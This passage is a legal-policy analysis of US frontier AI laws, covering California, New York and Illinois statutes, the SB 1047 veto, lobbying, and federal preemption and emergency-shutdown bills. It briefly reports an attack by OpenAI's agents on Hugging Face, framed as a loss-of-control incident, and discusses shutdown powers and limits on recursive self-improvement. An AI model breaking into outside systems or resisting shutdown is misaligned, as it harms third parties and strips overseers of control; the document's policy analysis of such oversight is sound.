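| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same dangers | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | No comparable system |
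| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate limit for repeat violations |

Lawyers disagree on how to describe the result. Levi and colleagues see an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. The texts of the California and New York laws support the second view. A developer can write one framework and one release report for both, and if it prepares every incident report within 72 hours, it will meet the general deadline in all three states. It must still make separate filings to separate offices, but that is a modest burden for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Illinois audit is a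 larger burden, though one audit a year is enough however many states the developer operates in, unless another state requires a different kind.

### Other states

Other state laws apply to frontier developers but don't address catastrophic risk. A California law requires developers of any size to publish documentation about their training data if their generative AI systems are offered to Californians. General laws on fraud, consumer protection and injury also apply, and by its terms, SB 53 adds to the duties in other laws.

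Connecticut's SB 5 does not appear to create a fourth law like these. Levi and colleagues counted Illinois as the third state to impose safety, transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers. In September, Jefferson Public Radio named only Illinois and New York as having laws similar to California's. But a count of broad frontier laws could leave out a statute with one narrower duty, such as protecting whistleblowers.

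Massachusetts could go further than any of these states. In September 2026, its Senate was considering a bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan. Unlike the Illinois audit, these evaluations could reveal that a model is dangerous even if the developer followed its own framework.

### California's voluntary verifiers

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws intended to create a reliable profession of AI auditors. SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the application requirements, the criteria for choosing these organisations and the procedures for suspending them.

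A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the outcome, and the company may not control the verifier. These rules address the risk in private auditing that a company might pay for a favourable report, but they do not remove it, because the company still chooses which verifier to hire and whether to rehire it.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out requiring developers to use a verifier or holding them liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that fears large lawsuits may therefore consider an audit worth the price.

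The companion law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct such audits without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the independence rules include bans on negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it and on auditing a company in which the auditor has a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

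Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, while California will register auditors by 2029 but does not yet require frontier developers to hire one.

### No licences or advance approval

None of the three frontier laws requires a licence to train a model or government approval to release one. In California a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials may first see the risk assessment at the same time as customers. New York comes closest to licensing, because a large developer may not operate there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's identity and ownership, and the filing provisions include no safety test. Illinois requires an annual audit, which does not depend on the release of any particular model.

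The laws also set no maximum level of risk and no test that every model must pass. A developer could in principle report a serious danger accurately, follow a permissive framework and release the model. These statutes alone would not stop the release, though customers and staff might object beforehand and the developer might still face lawsuits after an accident.

### Newsom's executive order

Newsom began to reconsider this approach nine days after signing the auditing laws. His executive order of September 18, 2026 followed a summer of AI security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The order required the Government Operations Agency to publish the requirements and criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, eight months early, and to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor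 Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports these dates and notes that the order did not itself require a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency.

The order could not easily have imposed new duties on companies, since it addressed state agencies and such duties generally need legislation. Newsom instead asked the agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. They were to consider whether verifiers should work inside frontier laboratories, whether verifiers should check the documents that developers already file, and how to require a kill switch. The agencies were also to broaden the definition of a reportable incident to include loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

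The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the resulting proposals on November 18. They would replace much of SB 53's approach. The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals make a strict state rule more likely, so a federal ceiling on state rules might save developers more.

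The new California laws were still only proposals in early December. On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the laws before the legislature passed them. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. A special session would let the laws take effect immediately. A new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, so the decision to call a special session was more likely to fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants independent verification and "real shutdown authority" in law.

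## How companies lobby in state capitals

Newsom's November 2026 proposals for independent testing and emergency shutdowns revive ideas from SB 1047, a California bill he vetoed in September 2024. Companies and investors had campaigned against it for months, and its author had already removed some of its main provisions to satisfy them. The same dispute led to the later laws in California, New York and Illinois.

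### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047, written by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. No model was that large in June 2024, when the Assembly's privacy committee analysed the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to prepare a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have banned releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and updated the compute threshold.

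The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that cost was $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Its opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and many Californian AI start-ups also criticised the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

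The cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups, but many of them built on open-weight models, and the bill created a problem for those models' developers. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies of its model unless somebody had retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made a model subject to the bill. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions. They cited leaked figures indicating that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that retraining starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot control such retraining, so start-ups had some reason to fear that fewer companies would publish them.

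### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's requests are the easiest to trace because the company set them out in detail. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would support it if lawmakers made all its proposed changes. Under those changes, developers would write and publish their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state could sue only if a developer had no plan, violated its plan or misrepresented it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked.

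Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, the law that California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers decide what their safety plans contain | Partly: developers write the plans but must take "reasonable care" | Yes |
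| Limit lawsuits before any harm occurs | Partly: fines only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders still possible earlier | Penalties for breaking or misrepresenting the plan, without proof of harm |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency takes over its main powers | No such office |
| Consider the plan's quality in deciding liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No liability rule |
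| Drop uniform prices for AI models and computing | Yes | No such rule |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | No such rule |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Only slightly | Covers employees responsible for safety risks |

Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and met the core concerns of Anthropic and others, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Calvin also credits academics and open-source developers, so Anthropic probably wasn't the only influence.

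In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the company's own version. It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain. It wrote that the federal government might in theory be better placed to handle catastrophic risks, since they concern national security, but doubted Congress would act in time.

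Wiener's concessions won him one cautious near-endorsement, but other opponents did not soften. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress had urged a veto shortly before the amendments. A further letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), described the bill as improved but still substantially flawed. The Assembly passed the bill anyway on August 28, by 41 votes to 9 in the count Ghaffary (2024) reported that day.

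### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill after an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

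A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the audits and the identity checks on cloud customers. Those changes mattered more than the change in which developers were covered. Newsom's earlier complaint about model size does not explain why he signed SB 53, because it kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for most duties, so they applied to even fewer developers.

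SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have counted the escape of a model's parameters, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 generally requires that someone has already been hurt. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been more likely to qualify under SB 1047, which was vetoed.

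SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline and the rule that companies keep unredacted documents for five years. This does not prove that Anthropic wrote California's policy. Newsom had promised in his veto message to consult academics and other technology experts, many of whom also favoured transparency rules. On liability, the law requires less of developers than Anthropic had suggested.

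Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to open support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later presented itself as a partner in the new laws. Its spokesperson said the company had worked with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) still opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it.

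### New York's bargaining after the vote

In New York, companies had another chance to change the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The governor can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, and the promised amendment brought it close to California's SB 53.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature initially approved independent audits, and attributes their removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The AI newsletter Transformer also blames industry opposition, in a passage quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Much of this bargaining is private, which makes it harder than in California to tell which company asked for a change.

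Companies did not get everything they wanted in New York. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline that Anthropic criticised in 2024 as a distraction for people handling an emergency. Its penalties for repeat violations are also higher than those in California's law.

### The rival Illinois bills

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some extreme harms caused by AI models. Munis reports that the bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

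A developer qualified for this protection only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A company that had already accepted the European requirements could therefore have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois with little extra work.

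Suppose a developer forgot to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a terrorist then used the model to make one. Under SB 3444, the victims would probably have had to show that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it. Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Munis that the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever causes harm through a highly dangerous activity. Bullock, cited earlier on Trump's executive order, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

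Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports. SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Its backers turned it into SB 315, which eventually passed.

By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the liability protection in SB 3444. She said the company had backed the bill because it could help align state laws with emerging national standards, and that it had said nothing about the liability provision. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because that provision was central to the bill. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, including its annual audits.

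SB 315 changed again before the Senate vote. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that amendments specified who could conduct the audits and what they should cover, protected companies' confidential information, delayed duties until 2028, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI had requested changes. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change, but the Republican leader had complained that the earlier text did not limit who could work as an auditor.

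TechNet still opposed the audits because no national standards existed for them. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, almost all of which have lawyers. This weakens the argument made by Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition linked to Andreessen Horowitz, that audits would force start-ups with few or no lawyers to spend scarce money on compliance. His warning that successful start-ups may soon pass the revenue threshold is a stronger argument.

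The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously. The day after the Senate vote, SB 3444 and another stalled frontier bill went back to the committee that decides which bills may advance. Within about a month, OpenAI had gone from supporting a liability shield to supporting what became the strictest state frontier law.

### Colorado, Connecticut and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

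The suits may have hastened the change, but Colorado might have weakened the act without them. Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and lawmakers had postponed it in 2025, before Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up its task force on state AI laws.

The tech trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

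In 2026, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Keith does not say why Fiefia withdrew it, so the withdrawal can't be counted as an industry victory. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill, and Utah lawmakers are now considering whether to require audits.

### Are states easier for industry to sway?

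State officials often change a bill's text when companies object, and a company may need to persuade only the governor. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version of SB 1047, even though the state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign a bill in exchange for a milder law than the one legislators had approved.

Companies have had less success in keeping states from regulating frontier AI at all. Within two years of Newsom's veto, three states had passed frontier laws, while Congress had passed none. Developers that want no rules have so far fared better in Washington, D.C., although a campaign there to block state AI laws also failed.

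The industry is also not united. In Illinois the two leading laboratories supported the final bill, TechNet and the start-up coalition opposed it, and it passed almost unanimously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from the endorsements that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. If so, legislators may have accepted Anthropic's amendments because the company offered support for a bill they already wanted to pass, which is different from having the power to block it.

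Spending could help to show how much effort each company made, but news accounts of these bills do not give any company's state lobbying total. Official disclosures would help only partly. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter and name the bills they worked on, but not to divide the total between bills, so a company that lobbied on both SB 53 and a data centre tax would report a single sum.

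### Does the first law become the template?

Better evidence supports the claim that companies accept similar laws in other states once one large state has passed one. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same basic structure in the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Fiefia's Utah proposal has several of the same parts. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states in effect create the national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

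Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, although they have only about 20% of the population. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports this estimate and OpenAI's testimony that aligned laws in the three states could set a national direction. Developers can reuse their Californian frameworks, so they lose little when another state copies the requirement.

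A template can also give companies an argument against stricter rules. Kudon told Illinois senators that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. The legislature kept the audits anyway. New York had removed audits only months earlier, so a concession companies win in one state may not carry over to the next.

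California's law spread partly because it required leading developers to do things many of them already did. Anthropic said in a statement reported by WAND that even SB 315 made the leading laboratories' voluntary practices a baseline for every developer. Colorado's 2024 act, the first broad state AI law, required more unfamiliar work from many more businesses, and the state later abandoned it.

Newsom's new proposals would also go well beyond what developers now do voluntarily. If California adopts them, OpenAI will have to decide whether it still wants other states to follow California's lead.

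## Washington: federal bills and the attempt to displace state law

Congress could spare OpenAI that decision by overriding California's rules. Since 2025 Republicans have tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through Congress and then through the president's powers. By early December 2026 these efforts had not displaced any state's frontier AI law.

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to their budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The ban included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general and scores of consumer groups also objected, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress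 To Override State AI Laws*.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. At the end of the year, House Republicans tried to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and failed again. Congress probably had the legal power to enact either version, but neither had enough votes.

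### Executive Order 14365

After these defeats, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband grants. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order's AI Litigation Task Force, part of the Justice Department, exists only to challenge state AI laws. The grant condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, roughly the money left over once a state has paid for its networks.

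The task force can sue, but a judge must agree that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. SB 53 is hard to challenge on the second ground because Congress has passed no law on frontier models. By late November 2026, the task force had not won a ruling striking down a state AI law. Colorado replaced its AI Act before a court ruled on the Justice Department's challenge.

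The administration may have had more success by writing to a state legislature. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, closely followed the Californian model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue and 15 days to report incidents. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it. Such pressure needs no legal authority, though it probably works best on legislators of the president's own party.

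In June, after defying the White House on AI, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. A single primary depends on many local matters, but Utah's Republican voters evidently did not punish him for his defiance.

### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as broad preemption combined with light regulation by existing agencies. States would have kept control over where companies build data centres and over their own use of AI. The framework had no legal force unless Congress enacted it.

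Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had already released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override at least some state AI laws but preserve some of the states' consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn had led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025. Her draft suggests that she objected mainly to displacing state laws without federal rules to replace them.

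The administration also tried to use existing federal law to preempt state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. The statement relies on implied preemption, the rule that federal law overrides a conflicting state law even if Congress never wrote a clause saying so. The FTC cited Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that would be preempted, although Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier.

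The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law it enforces, and a court can reject that interpretation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The preemption theory also seems poorly suited to frontier AI laws, since a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without deceiving anyone. By late November the policy statement was still a proposal, and no court had ruled on its theory.

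### From the June draft to the July bill

Two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have made the most serious attempt at a federal frontier law. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covered topics from workforce training to international standards, and would have required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers and stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

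The draft's two sponsors argued in an accompanying Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI's risks cross state lines and that a law written by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of government. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year freeze in a joint letter. They predicted that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

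After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors moved the frontier provisions that fell under the Commerce Department into a separate bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925 and referred to two House committees. Trahan's office said in a press release, on Capitol Releases, that the new bill narrowed the preemption of state law. States would lose power over fewer subjects, but the new clause has no time limit. Fiefia's complaint in December about a three-year freeze therefore fits the June draft better than the July bill. The July bill also left out the draft's whistleblower protections.

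### Which developers the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, sorts developers into three tiers by their spending on AI and their revenue. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
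| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

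The spending test covers some companies that escape the heavier duties under state law. A laboratory with a lot of investment but few customers might earn $100 million over three years and spend $2 billion on AI development. It would be a large developer under the federal bill but fall well below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, presented the spending test as protection for start-ups. It does protect most start-ups, but not the few that compete directly with the leading laboratories.

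A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is a weakness if training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computation, say 4 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

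### Frameworks, audits and incidents

The federal bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California does. Unlike California's law, it would also have the under secretary set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements were demanding, a company could not satisfy the law by making and keeping very modest promises.

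The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The company would publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It could require auditors to work on its premises and take no copies away, but could not make their pay depend on the result.

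The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53. Theft of model parameters and loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 probably met this definition. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

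The maximum penalty for breaking these duties would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. States would lose the power to write some of their own rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the federal duties. If the US attorney general also sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

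### Licensed verifiers

Besides being audited against their own frameworks, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether those frameworks and the companies' safeguards were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and examine models the company uses only internally. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and set out its methods in advance.

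Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects $500 billion in benefits and estimates a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. If the verifier instead estimates a 6% chance, the expected loss is $600 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities reliably, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite results about the same model.

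After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to developers that refuse access or fail to report, but do not clearly apply to one that openly rejects the verifier's advice. The Commerce Department might close this gap through its regulations. A rejection would also appear in the developer's report to the department.

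The verifier would have a strong reason to report problems. The under secretary must revoke its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all liability for a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

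### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order any frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that is merely foreseeable and material, the secretary would have considerable discretion over what counts as imminent.

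A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within another 30. During that time courts could hear constitutional objections but could not otherwise review the order. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

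Emergency orders would do much less about open-weight models that people had already downloaded. An order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind an unrelated person running a downloaded copy.

The section would also limit the president by making these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions but give the government less flexibility to respond to a danger that did not fit the procedure.

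### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets. A state might argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes no "new" obligations. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary suggest that the section also covers existing laws, but a court would have to decide between the two readings.

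The ban on state rules would reach more companies than the federal duties would. The duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model from state rules. If a state required incident reports from a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the ban would appear to void the requirement, and the developer would not have to report to the federal government either. The bill can therefore remove regulation from smaller developers while increasing it for the largest.

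The ban would also begin before the federal duties. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. Very large developers would not need to hire a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for clients. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on standards for AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But in a statement on Capitol Releases, it asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

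States would keep laws of general application, child protection laws, and rules for people and businesses that use AI. They would also keep control over the AI their governments buy. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they protect employees and do not require developers to disclose anything.

California's proposals of November 2026 make Section 9(b) less valuable to developers than it seemed in July. The clause would block the state from requiring independent testing, but it does not mention emergency shutdowns or limits on recursive self-improvement. A state safety standard might also survive if it did not require disclosure or an audit. Developers could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal procedure for emergency orders, but they would need a judge to find implied preemption, which is much less certain than relying on an express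 preemption clause.

### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would change the federal rules from a maximum into a minimum that states could exceed. For example, California's general 15-day deadline for incident reports would give way to the federal 72-hour deadline, but a state could require reports within 48 hours. The outline also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues.

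Politico reported that Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte. Her office had not released the full text by November 29, so the July bill remains the only complete version.

At the December panel with Fiefia and Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggested another way out of the dispute. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and ordinary conflict preemption could deal with the remaining clashes, as Keith reports. This would give companies a more uniform law, but at the level of the strictest state.

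### Other federal bills

Most of the other proposals deal with what developers may build or when the government may intervene. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys them, and a press release from Rep. Whitesides's office describes another bill on self-improving AI.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Covered companies must be able to shut down their AI systems; the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
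| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna | Bars models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead testing and verification of models |
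| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | George Whitesides, Pat Harrigan and others | NIST would track how far AI systems can improve themselves |

Under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, officials could order a shutdown when AI systems cause a catastrophe, while the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order before any harm. Lieu's bill would also require companies to build the means to shut a system down. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be of little use if the developer no longer had the technical ability to obey it.

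The Sanders and Casar bill is much more restrictive. It defines superintelligence by criteria that include the ability to accelerate AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. How many models the bill covers depends heavily on whether a model must meet all of the criteria or only some. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an outside company's systems, so under a loose reading the bill could cover existing models.

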